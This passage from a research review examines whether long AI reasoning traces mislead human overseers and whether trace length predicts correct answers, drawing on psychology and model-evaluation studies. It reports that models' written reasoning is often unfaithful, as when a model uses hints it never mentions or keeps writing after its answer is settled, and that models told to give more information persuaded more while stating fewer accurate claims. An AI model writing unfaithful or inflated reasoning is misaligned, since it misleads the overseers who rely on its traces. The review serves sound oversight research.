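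Even without padding, explaining a claim can make it more believable. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed studies in which people explained why something might be true or imagined it happening. Afterwards they were more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it would account for the evidence. Looking at the evidence from that one side makes the possibility seem more plausible to them. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it.

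The people in these studies produced the explanations themselves, while an overseer reads an existing one. Readers may be affected similarly, since Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it. Someone who follows a derivation of option C line by line thinks mostly about how C could be right, and little about how D could be.

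If Koehler's account is correct, length may matter less than whether there is any explanation, because a short one can make a reader assume that C is right just as well as a long one can. Confidence should then rise most when a brief explanation is added to a bare answer, and further length should add little. An overseer who has to explain how D could be the answer should also become more confident in D.

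### Simple explanations and complex ones

More material does not always make an explanation more convincing. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments in which people preferred simpler explanations, meaning those with fewer causes, when the explanations were otherwise equal. For example, they preferred one disease that accounted for both of a patient's symptoms to two diseases that accounted for one each. They also thought the simpler explanations were more likely to be true.

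This preference is often sensible, because two independent causes are less likely to occur together than either is alone. But people take it too far. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the single disease, and one in 20 has each of the other two, independently. Then one patient in 400 has both, which makes the complex explanation 2.5 times as probable as the simple one. Lombrozo's participants tended to stay with the simple explanation until the complex one was about four times as probable.

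People can prefer more complex explanations of everyday events to simpler ones. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) found this preference when they had people judge real explanations from the discussion site Reddit. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a controlled follow-up in which participants read one of two possible causal mechanisms or both together, and preferred the explanation with both.

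Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. The probability of an explanation, given the evidence, depends on two things:

P(explanation | evidence) ∝ P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation)

An extra cause makes an explanation less likely before the evidence is considered, but it may improve the fit with the evidence, as complex explanations often fit better. People may treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits. In a messy everyday case with many facts to account for, the second consideration can outweigh the first.

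Other work also suggests that the preference for simplicity depends on the case. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults pairs of simple and complex explanations, and the strength of the preference varied with how the causes and effects were connected. *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* (Lim, 2018) proposes that people look for explanations about as complex as the event being explained.

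A long explanation can still be simple in Lombrozo's sense. Its simplicity seems to depend on how many of its causes are themselves unexplained, a measure used in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017). A 40-step derivation from one principle has a single starting point, so its length needn't count against it. A two-line answer that relies on three unrelated assumptions may seem contrived. Experiments on overseers should therefore vary the number of words separately from the number of assumptions.

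### When length should sway an overseer

The evidence seems to fit a limited claim better than a general rule that longer explanations are more convincing. Readers seem to use length as a clue when judging the content takes too much effort or is too difficult, and perhaps when they have nothing to compare it with. Each condition suggests a prediction about how overseers will respond to reasoning that researchers have lengthened without adding evidence.

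Longer reasoning should sway overseers more when they have little reason to care about the verdict. If researchers pay one group a flat fee and another for each correct judgment, longer reasoning should lower the threshold for accepting an answer (c) more in the flat-fee group, with little change in the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones (d'). Petty and Cacioppo's work supports this prediction most directly, although they measured agreement with opinions, not detection of errors.

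Paying for accuracy should help much less if the overseer can't follow the reasoning. Researchers can test this by having overseers solve similar problems beforehand and comparing those who did well with those who did badly. The neuroscience studies suggest that the weaker group would be more easily swayed, but they are less clear about whether expertise helps people tell good explanations from bad ones. In *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate-level training, and experts rated good explanations at 1.53 and bad ones at −0.66, a much wider gap than in their 2016 study (1.76 and 0.53). Yet Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that people with more expertise were better at telling the two apart. Expertise may therefore make overseers harder to sway without making them much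 better at catching errors.

The least certain prediction is that an overseer who sees only a long case for option C will be more easily swayed than one who also sees a short, sound case for D. Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good and a bad explanation side by side and let them choose either one or "both are equal". People picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned neuroscience, but only 51.7% when just the bad one did, so irrelevant detail still influenced people who could see a better explanation. Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis found larger effects in studies where the same people saw material with and without neuroscience. Comparison may help people notice a circular argument, but it also makes the extra detail easier to notice. A test on overseers should therefore include a condition with two cases of equal length, to separate the benefit of seeing a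 rival case from the effect of seeing that one case is longer.

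## Is longer model reasoning a sign of a right answer?

Unlike added detail in a claim, a reasoning trace can justify more confidence in an answer. How much more depends on how often similar traces accompany right answers and how often they accompany wrong ones.

### How much a trace should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It uses odds, the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

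odds after seeing the trace = odds before × P(trace | right answer) / P(trace | wrong answer)

Suppose a reader gives an answer a 60% chance of being right and then sees a long, fluent trace. In this invented example, such a trace accompanies 90% of the model's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 54 of the 60 right ones and 32 of the 40 wrong ones come with such a trace, so the chance that the answer is right rises to 54 out of 86, or about 63%.

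A second reader believes a trace like this is four times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. This reader's odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. Both readers are right to become more confident, but the second reader's confidence rises by 26 percentage points when the evidence justifies a rise of 3.

This example covers only what a reader can notice at a glance, and checking the steps gives further evidence. If the reader would find a mistake in half of the traces that end in a wrong answer, and in no others, then finding no mistake is twice as likely when the answer is right. This raises the probability that the answer is right from 60% to 75%. A reader who knows less about the subject would find fewer of the mistakes, so finding none would be weaker evidence.

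### Bad steps and right answers

If a trace has 20 steps, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model still reaches the right answer half the time when its trace contains a mistake, it is right 68% of the time overall (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5).

With 40 such steps, only 13% of traces have no mistakes, and the model is right 56% of the time. But if the extra 20 steps are checks that let the model recover from mistakes 80% of the time, it is right 83% of the time. So the extra steps can raise or lower accuracy, depending on what they do.

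*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives an extreme example of models reaching right answers through invalid steps. The researchers trained models on artificial grade-school maths problems with reasoning traces that a program could check. Models trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems of the familiar kind correctly, but never produced a valid trace. The gap between right answers and valid traces grew as problems became harder than those in training. Because the researchers deliberately trained these models on bad traces, the experiment doesn't show how large the gap is in commercial systems.

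### Hard questions draw long traces

In most studies that pool many questions, wrong answers have longer reasoning traces than right ones. *U-Space* (2026) compared the traces of three models on four benchmarks. The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, although the two groups overlapped substantially. *MolecularIQ* (2026) found the same pattern in chemistry, where the ten best models wrote longer responses to questions they always got wrong than to questions they always got right.

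Much of this gap comes from how hard the questions are. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, sorted competition maths problems into three groups by how often each model solved them. A version of DeepSeek R1 used an average of 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the easiest third, 15,500 on the middle third and 28,400 on the hardest.

When an overseer can't tell how hard a question is, a long reasoning trace suggests that it is hard and that the answer is therefore less reliable. If the overseer already knows the question is hard and has allowed for that, a long trace is no reason to trust the answer even less.

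The pattern has exceptions. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), most models did slightly better when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 in the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 in the longest. But the correlation between trace length and score was statistically significant for only two models, and small for both.

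Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured the relationship between reasoning length and accuracy for eight model settings on four benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.59. They calculated it from the average accuracy of five groups of reasoning traces, which removes most of the variation between individual traces, so length is a much weaker guide to whether a single answer is right. The result also depended on how much reasoning the model did. For the larger GPT-OSS model on its low-effort setting, longer traces went with higher accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, possibly because a model that reasons very little often stops too soon. On the high-effort setting, longer traces went with lower accuracy on all four, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.97.

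The length of a model's reasoning is a modest clue to whether an individual answer is right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites work by Devic and colleagues in which ranking reasoning models' answers by trace length put a right answer ahead of a wrong one 62% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Several answers to the same question

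To remove the effect of difficulty, researchers have a model answer the same question many times and compare the traces. Hassid and colleagues collected 20 answers per question from four models. They then scored each model three times, using its shortest trace for each question, then its longest, then one picked at random. The maths questions came from three competitions with 30 problems each, and the science questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice problems.

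| Accuracy (%) | Maths: shortest | Maths: random | Maths: longest | Science: shortest | Science: random | Science: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

These results let us calculate the ratio in Bayes' rule. DeepSeek R1's odds of being right in maths were 3.59 for a random trace and 1.43 for the longest of 20. Learning that a trace is the longest should therefore multiply a reader's odds by about 0.4, whereas the second reader in the invented example multiplied them by 4. Learning that a trace is the shortest is weaker evidence, and should multiply the odds by about 1.4. But overseers rarely see 20 attempts, so they usually can't tell whether a trace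 is long for its question. And on the hardest third of the science questions, right and wrong traces were about equally long.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, ran a similar test on ten models, with 16 traces per question. They subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy before correlating the two. For most models, shorter traces were more often right, especially on harder maths. On easier maths the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models were occasionally more accurate with longer traces.

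Feng and colleagues also had another model map each trace and mark the approaches that the first model had tried and abandoned. The share of steps in these abandoned attempts predicted errors more consistently than length did, in all ten models and in both maths and science. When the researchers removed the abandoned attempts from incorrect traces, the models' accuracy rose substantially. Failed attempts therefore seem to do some harm by influencing the reasoning that follows, and a trace's length is partly a sign of how many it contains.

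When a model revises its reasoning is also linked to whether its answer is right. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 reasoning traces from a small model, Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Many traces that led to a right answer contained an early correction, but in those that led to a wrong answer, the model kept revising until the end. In the last twentieth of a trace on the 2024 problems, the model was retracting or redoing something in 4–5% of segments when the answer was right and 21–25% when it was wrong.

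Discarding traces of more than 10,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 82.9%, but lowering the limit to 8,000 reduced it to 71.9%. This drop may be an artifact rather than evidence that mid-length traces are especially good. If the percentages were simple shares of the remaining traces, the roughly 340 traces between 8,000 and 10,000 words long would have to contain more than 440 right answers. The averages may instead count a problem as failed once the limit has removed all its traces.

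*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) provides better evidence that traces can be too short. On questions that a model sometimes got right, accuracy was highest when the trace was about as long as the average correct trace for that question, or slightly shorter. Accuracy was lower for traces shorter or longer than that. Length made little difference on very easy and very hard questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also reports that accuracy rises with length, peaks, and then drops considerably for extremely long traces.

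Moderate differences in length may not matter much. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split each question's answers at the median length. On GPQA, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half. The same was true of coding tasks when they split attempts by the number of actions. This is compatible with Hassid and colleagues' results, which compare extremes of length and show smaller gaps in science than in maths. But wrong answers in the longer half varied more from one attempt to the next.

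People may also expect long reasoning to be a good sign because of how other people behave. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared human and model attempts at the same visual puzzles. People spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones at the same puzzle, while models' traces were longer for failed attempts. One explanation is that people often give up early when they are stuck, but models keep writing. The pattern was similar on intuitive reasoning questions. On a third task, about relations between things, whether models' failed or successful attempts were longer depended on the method of analysis, and each model made only five to eight errors. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by one.

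### Reasoning helps overall, and sometimes hurts

Models can still benefit from reasoning. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, on five benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Without reasoning, the models got fewer than half of their attempts right on an average of 36.9% of problems. With reasoning, that figure fell to 13.6%, and it fell for both sizes on all five benchmarks.

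Along with the gain, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger model on GPQA-Diamond, 74% of pairs of wrong answers matched with reasoning, compared with 61% without it. Getting the same answer after asking again is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

Hägele and colleagues' work shows how one set of models can produce apparently contradictory results:

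- Accuracy was lower on questions that drew longer reasoning.
- On any one question, the longer and shorter halves of the answers were about equally accurate.
- Giving the models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy.

Only the last result comes from changing how much the model reasons. In the other two comparisons, the researchers didn't set the length, and the model may have written more because the question was hard for it.

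Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes models worse. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the "controlled" version, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, using token limits and phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink". In the "natural" version, they didn't specify a length, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

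Their simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange. The answer was always 2, but the questions also contained up to five irrelevant statements about probability or irrelevant pieces of code. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning. With more reasoning, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% for the probability statements and about 80% for the code. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five probability statements, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the probability statements, and it improved with the code when asked to reason more.

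The two versions support different conclusions. Claude Opus 4 did worse when the researchers requested more reasoning, so the request caused the fall. DeepSeek R1's much larger fall might have happened because it wrote more when it was already confused.

Gema and colleagues found a possible cause in the reasoning traces, which often turned to the irrelevant material, then to the simple answer, then back to the irrelevant material. Something similar happened when models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it example students with their grades largely fixed this. In logic puzzles with many linked clues, when models set their own reasoning length, the longest traces again led to less accurate answers, but requesting more reasoning had mixed effects.

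The researchers designed or selected these tasks to expose the problem, and on standard arithmetic tests accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. Their results show that extra reasoning can cause errors, but not that it usually does. Althoubi's comparison, in which reasoning helped a great deal, is a better guide to the average effect on benchmarks of this kind.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

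A reader who takes a trace as evidence usually assumes it is *faithful*, meaning that the written steps are what led the model to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes several experiments that cast doubt on this. In some, researchers put a hint in the question, and models frequently used it without mentioning it in the trace. Other work suggests traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer.

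Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a reasoning trace models need. They took 1,880 traces that had led to right answers on two sets of maths problems. They cut each trace off after each successive step and made the model answer immediately, to find the earliest point at which it answered correctly. Across four models, the steps after that point made up between 61% and 93% of the trace on average. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, at least half of the traces needed only the first step. On the harder set, QwQ 32B's traces averaged 46 steps, but the typical one needed only one.

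This method probably overstates how early models settle on an answer, because it counts the first right answer even if it was a lucky guess or the model would have changed it a few steps later. It also leaves out traces that ended in wrong answers. But *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different method. It used the internal states of nine models to estimate when each had settled on its answer, and the most common mismatch was reasoning that continued after that point.

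Late steps of this kind are weak evidence. If a model has already settled on option C, its "double-check" may be almost as likely to arrive at C when C is wrong as when C is right. A reader who treats the check as a second opinion makes the same mistake as the reader who went from 60% to 86%.

### More facts, less accurate facts

Political persuasion is a clearer case of elaboration being more convincing but less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) analyzed about 91,000 conversations in which AI models tried to change people's political views. The researchers randomly assigned the models' instructions, counted the checkable claims and estimated their accuracy. Telling models to provide more information made them more persuasive, but for one model it also reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

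A conversation with more claims can contain more true ones even if its accuracy is lower. For example, if a model made 10 claims at 78% accuracy in one conversation and 25 at 62% in another (the claim counts are hypothetical), the second would contain 15 or 16 true claims instead of about 8, and 9 or 10 false ones instead of about 2. A listener who couldn't tell which claims were true would pick up more true information from the second conversation, but also more false information.

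Each model received randomly chosen instructions, so harder topics can't explain the drop in accuracy, whereas harder questions can explain why long traces are less accurate. But the instruction changed more than length. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it knows well, which needn't happen when it writes more steps of algebra.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted which humans were more persuasive. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, its advantage disappeared. But participants in both studies were reporting their political attitudes, not deciding whether an answer was correct.

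## When only the length changes, do people trust the answer more?

The length of a model's reasoning is at best a modest clue to whether its answer is right, and unusually long reasoning is often a sign that the answer is wrong. To test whether people still trust an answer more when it comes with more text, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only the amount of text. Few experiments have done this, and their results conflict.

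### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers. Some people saw GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and others saw a small version of GPT-4o's answers to trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

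Each answer came in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. The briefest answers gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median of 9 words. For the short answers, the researchers told the model to explain itself in as few words as possible, and the median was 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long answers had no length limit and a median of 64 to 115 words. No participant saw the same question twice, but each question appeared about equally often in every version across participants, so differences between questions can't explain differences between lengths.

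Stated certainty had a strong effect. People gave higher estimates after "I am sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest after "I am not sure". Length mattered too. Short reasons made people more confident than no reasons, and long reasons made them more confident than short ones. The Bayes factor for long over short was 25, meaning that the results were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it didn't. For short reasons over none, it was above 100. (A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for an effect is, not how large the effect is.)

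The participants gave probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting answers, so their judgments don't directly yield a hit rate. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

For example, suppose someone rates three right answers at 90%, 70% and 60%, and two wrong answers at 80% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher rating in four of them, so the AUC is 0.67. If longer explanations raised all five ratings by 5 points, the AUC would still be 0.67, because the order wouldn't change. Like d', then, the AUC measures discrimination separately from general readiness to believe. Under the assumptions of signal detection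 theory, each can be calculated from the other:

AUC = Φ(d' / √2)

Here Φ is the reverse of the function z, and gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point.

Long explanations made people more confident but no better at judging whether answers were correct. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no reasons (d' of about 0.14 and 0.25), both close to guessing. The Bayes factor for a difference between them was 0.23, so the results were about four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

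This is the clearest experimental support for the worry about length, but participants had little chance to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most knew too little about the exam subjects to check an explanation of any length. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. The researchers also assigned the certainty phrases without regard to whether the answer was right, so the phrases shifted people's ratings for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A separate group of 122 people, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of about 0.6.

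The other weakness is that the long and short versions differed in content as well as length. One question was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's long, confident explanation was that the carts move together, and that their kinetic energies and momenta differ because their masses do. Its short, confident explanation was that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false. The short, unsure version ended with a different option as the correct answer. Readers had good reason to trust the long version more in this case.

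### Matching stated certainty to the model's own confidence

Since people pay so much attention to stated certainty, Steyvers and colleagues suggest including "I am sure" in a model's answer only when the answer is likely to be right. For the exam questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did.

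The researchers simulated the remedy using the judgments they already had, keeping only those where the stated certainty matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for instance, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or less, and "sure" when it was more than 75%.

| AUC | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
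| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People's estimates also came closer to the models' real accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the average gap fell from 26 percentage points to 15. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the remedy look better than it would in practice. But the average AUC for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, still higher than with ordinary explanations.

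Matching didn't make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They got better at recognizing when the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know which other option to choose. That limitation matters less to an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer than to someone who needs the right one. The simulation also didn't account for length, so it doesn't show whether people would still trust a wrong answer more when its explanation is long than when it is short.

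The remedy is limited by how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. In a simulated example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model with an AUC of 0.71, about average for published results, would have to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's, by as much as 19.5% on grade-school maths problems.

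The way an interface displays uncertainty also affects how much people agree with the AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. A single marking for the whole output didn't increase agreement in this way, and it made people less confident in their own final answers.

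### A hiring task in which length made no difference

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged whether each new candidate should be hired, first alone and again after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A formula determined the right answers, and participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

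After the first 20 candidates, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted for more in the formula than either of the other two scores. The AI never had this score, and the researchers told participants so. In the second half of the task, participants therefore had a good reason to overrule the AI when its recommendation conflicted with what they knew.

One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". The other two groups saw reasoning that the researchers had condensed from Gemini's much longer original. The extensive version gave three reasons for the recommendation in separate paragraphs. The brief version gave only the first reason, followed by the decision.

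In an example from Chen and colleagues, the AI advises against a candidate with the lowest education score and a middling experience score. The brief version, about 60 words long, cites someone the company had turned down who had the same experience and much better education. The extensive version, about 180 words long, adds that the company had hired people with so little education only when they had the most experience, and that this candidate resembles those it usually rejects.

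| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, people know more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra score (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When people knew something the AI didn't, brief reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4 percentage points. Tripling the length of the reasoning added only another 0.4 points. Both groups that saw reasoning gained less from the personality score than the group that saw none. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads people to neglect their own knowledge, and that shortening it doesn't solve the problem.

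The extensive version hardly changed agreement in the hiring task, and this result is convincing partly because people also waited longer for that version, which could have raised agreement. The text appeared at 20 words per second, so the extra wait was about six seconds in the example. Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their thinking, commonly took thinking time as a sign of effort.

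The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Each gain is the difference between the two halves of the task, and Chen and colleagues report that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was sensible. The gain may therefore be smaller with reasoning partly because people were more accurate to begin with. It was also 1.2 points smaller with extensive reasoning than with brief reasoning, so the extra length may have done slight harm. Because the agreement figures combine right and wrong recommendations, they don't show whether people's acceptance of wrong recommendations rose faster than their acceptance of right ones.

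### A small study of error detection

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people caught wrong answers of different lengths. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 answers from GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a certain assumption. Eight answers were right, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. They sorted the answers, which were 42 to 150 words long, into three groups by length.

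| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| 95% interval for wrong answers caught | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |

These estimates correspond to a d' of about −0.1 for short answers, 1.0 for medium ones and 0.3 for long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" that gives readers enough reasoning to think about without overwhelming them.

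The evidence for this is weak. Each of the three groups had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, and each answer appeared at only one length. If the errors in the medium group happened to be easier to spot, the results would look the same. The intervals are wide and overlap, and they may still understate the uncertainty, because the statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between the 24 people, each of whom judged all 15 answers.

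The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so each wrong answer contradicted the argument above it. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Missing a contradiction like this is different from being persuaded by a plausible but faulty argument. Such arguments are the main concern about persuasive reasoning, but the study contained none.

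### A ceiling at about 50 words?

Steyvers and colleagues found an effect of length and Chen and colleagues didn't, possibly because the two studies compared different lengths. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) had people in Japan choose routes with advice from an AI, with explanations ranging from 50 to 1,000 Japanese characters. People accepted the advice more often when the explanation had 300 or 1,000 characters than when it had 50, but acceptance didn't differ significantly between 100, 300 and 1,000 characters. According to Maehigashi and Yamada, 100 characters is about 50 words of English. If the other lengths convert at the same rate, the results of the three studies are consistent with each other.

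| Study | Shorter version (words) | Longer version (words) | Effect of the longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 9 | 24–34 | More confidence |
| Steyvers and colleagues | 24–34 | 64–115 | More confidence |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | 25 | 150 or 500 | More acceptance |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | 50 | 150 or 500 | No significant difference |
| Chen and colleagues | 60 | 180 | No significant difference |

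Length had an effect only in comparisons where the shorter version had fewer than about 35 words, which is hardly enough for one complete reason. Once people had 50 or 60 words, more text made no measurable difference. This fits Koehler's account of explanation, which implies that a brief explanation should persuade about as well as a long one. Explanations can also affect people without differing in length. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) kept its explanations similar in length and found that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations, whether its prediction was right or wrong.

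The 50-word figure is a rough guess from three quite different tasks, and a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that length has no effect. Choosing a route is also partly a matter of taste, so Maehigashi and Yamada's results show what persuades people, not whether it leads them into mistakes. Above all, the longest explanation in the table has about 500 words, while DeepSeek R1's reasoning on a competition maths problem averages well over 10,000 tokens. People might stop reading something that long, or its length might impress them, but none of these experiments tested either possibility.

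### Does the extra length carry extra content?

The long explanations may also have persuaded people because they contained better arguments. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the content of AI responses to factual claims and opinions, which they showed to 304 people. Responses with little detail contained one fact and one source, while detailed ones contained at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Detail raised the odds that people would switch sides by a factor of about 2.4.

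On the factual claims, the AI was always right, so being persuaded helped people, and their accuracy rose from 63% before they saw its response to 80% afterwards. This design can't show whether detail would have been just as persuasive in support of a false claim. Wu and colleagues also found that stronger wording wasn't always more persuasive. Responses in a neutral tone made people switch sides more often than hesitant ones did, but responses with phrases such as "undoubtedly" were not clearly more persuasive than the hesitant ones.

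Other recent studies also suggest that content matters more than length, though in most of them the two changed together. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), tailoring answers to the user's context made them 21 words longer. Answer length didn't predict persuasiveness, but the analysis couldn't separate length from tailoring. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) looked at students who had told an AI tutor they were confused. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding afterwards, and longer replies with worse understanding and more confusion, but the tutor may have written more for students with harder problems.

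Extra content can mislead people too. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants saw two responses to the same query, one objectively better than the other. Many trusted the worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

Chen and colleagues' extensive version also contained two additional reasons but was no more persuasive, so extra content alone can't explain why the experiments disagree. Those reasons may have added little because they came from the same ten hiring decisions that participants had already studied. But in the example with the carts, only the longer of the two confident explanations gave a sound argument. Extra text might therefore be more persuasive when it gives people their first good reason than when it gives them a third.

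### Seeing several lengths or only one

The experiments also differed in whether people could compare lengths. Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant all three lengths mixed together, so a nine-word answer might seem short after a hundred-word one. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each participant saw reasoning of only one length for all 40 candidates and had no other length to compare it with. The studies of irrelevant neuroscience showed a similar pattern, with larger effects when the same people saw material both with and without the neuroscience.

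If length persuades people because they compare longer explanations with shorter ones, overseers who always see one model's reasoning in one format should be less affected than those who see outputs of very different lengths. Researchers could test this by repeating Steyvers and colleagues' experiment with each person seeing explanations of only one length, and with lengths ranging from 60 words to several thousand across participants.

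A less likely explanation for the different results is that one experiment measured confidence and the other measured decisions. A small rise in confidence might not change a decision, which would explain why Chen and colleagues found no effect. But Maehigashi and Yamada found that longer explanations changed how often people accepted the AI's advice without changing their ratings of trust.

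## Does seeing the reasoning help people catch wrong answers?

An AI's reasoning, whatever its length, may persuade people to accept a wrong answer by giving them reasons to believe it, or help them catch the mistake by giving them steps to check. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers compare people who see the reasoning with people who see only the answer, and count the right and wrong answers each group accepts.

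### Five ways to present an exam answer

Palod and colleagues made this comparison for several kinds of reasoning at once, using R1's answers to the university entrance problems. They tested the bare answer, the full trace, the trace summary, the one-sided explanation written after the fact, and a format with arguments both for and against the answer. Each person had eight problems, four that were the same for everyone and four drawn at random from a larger set.

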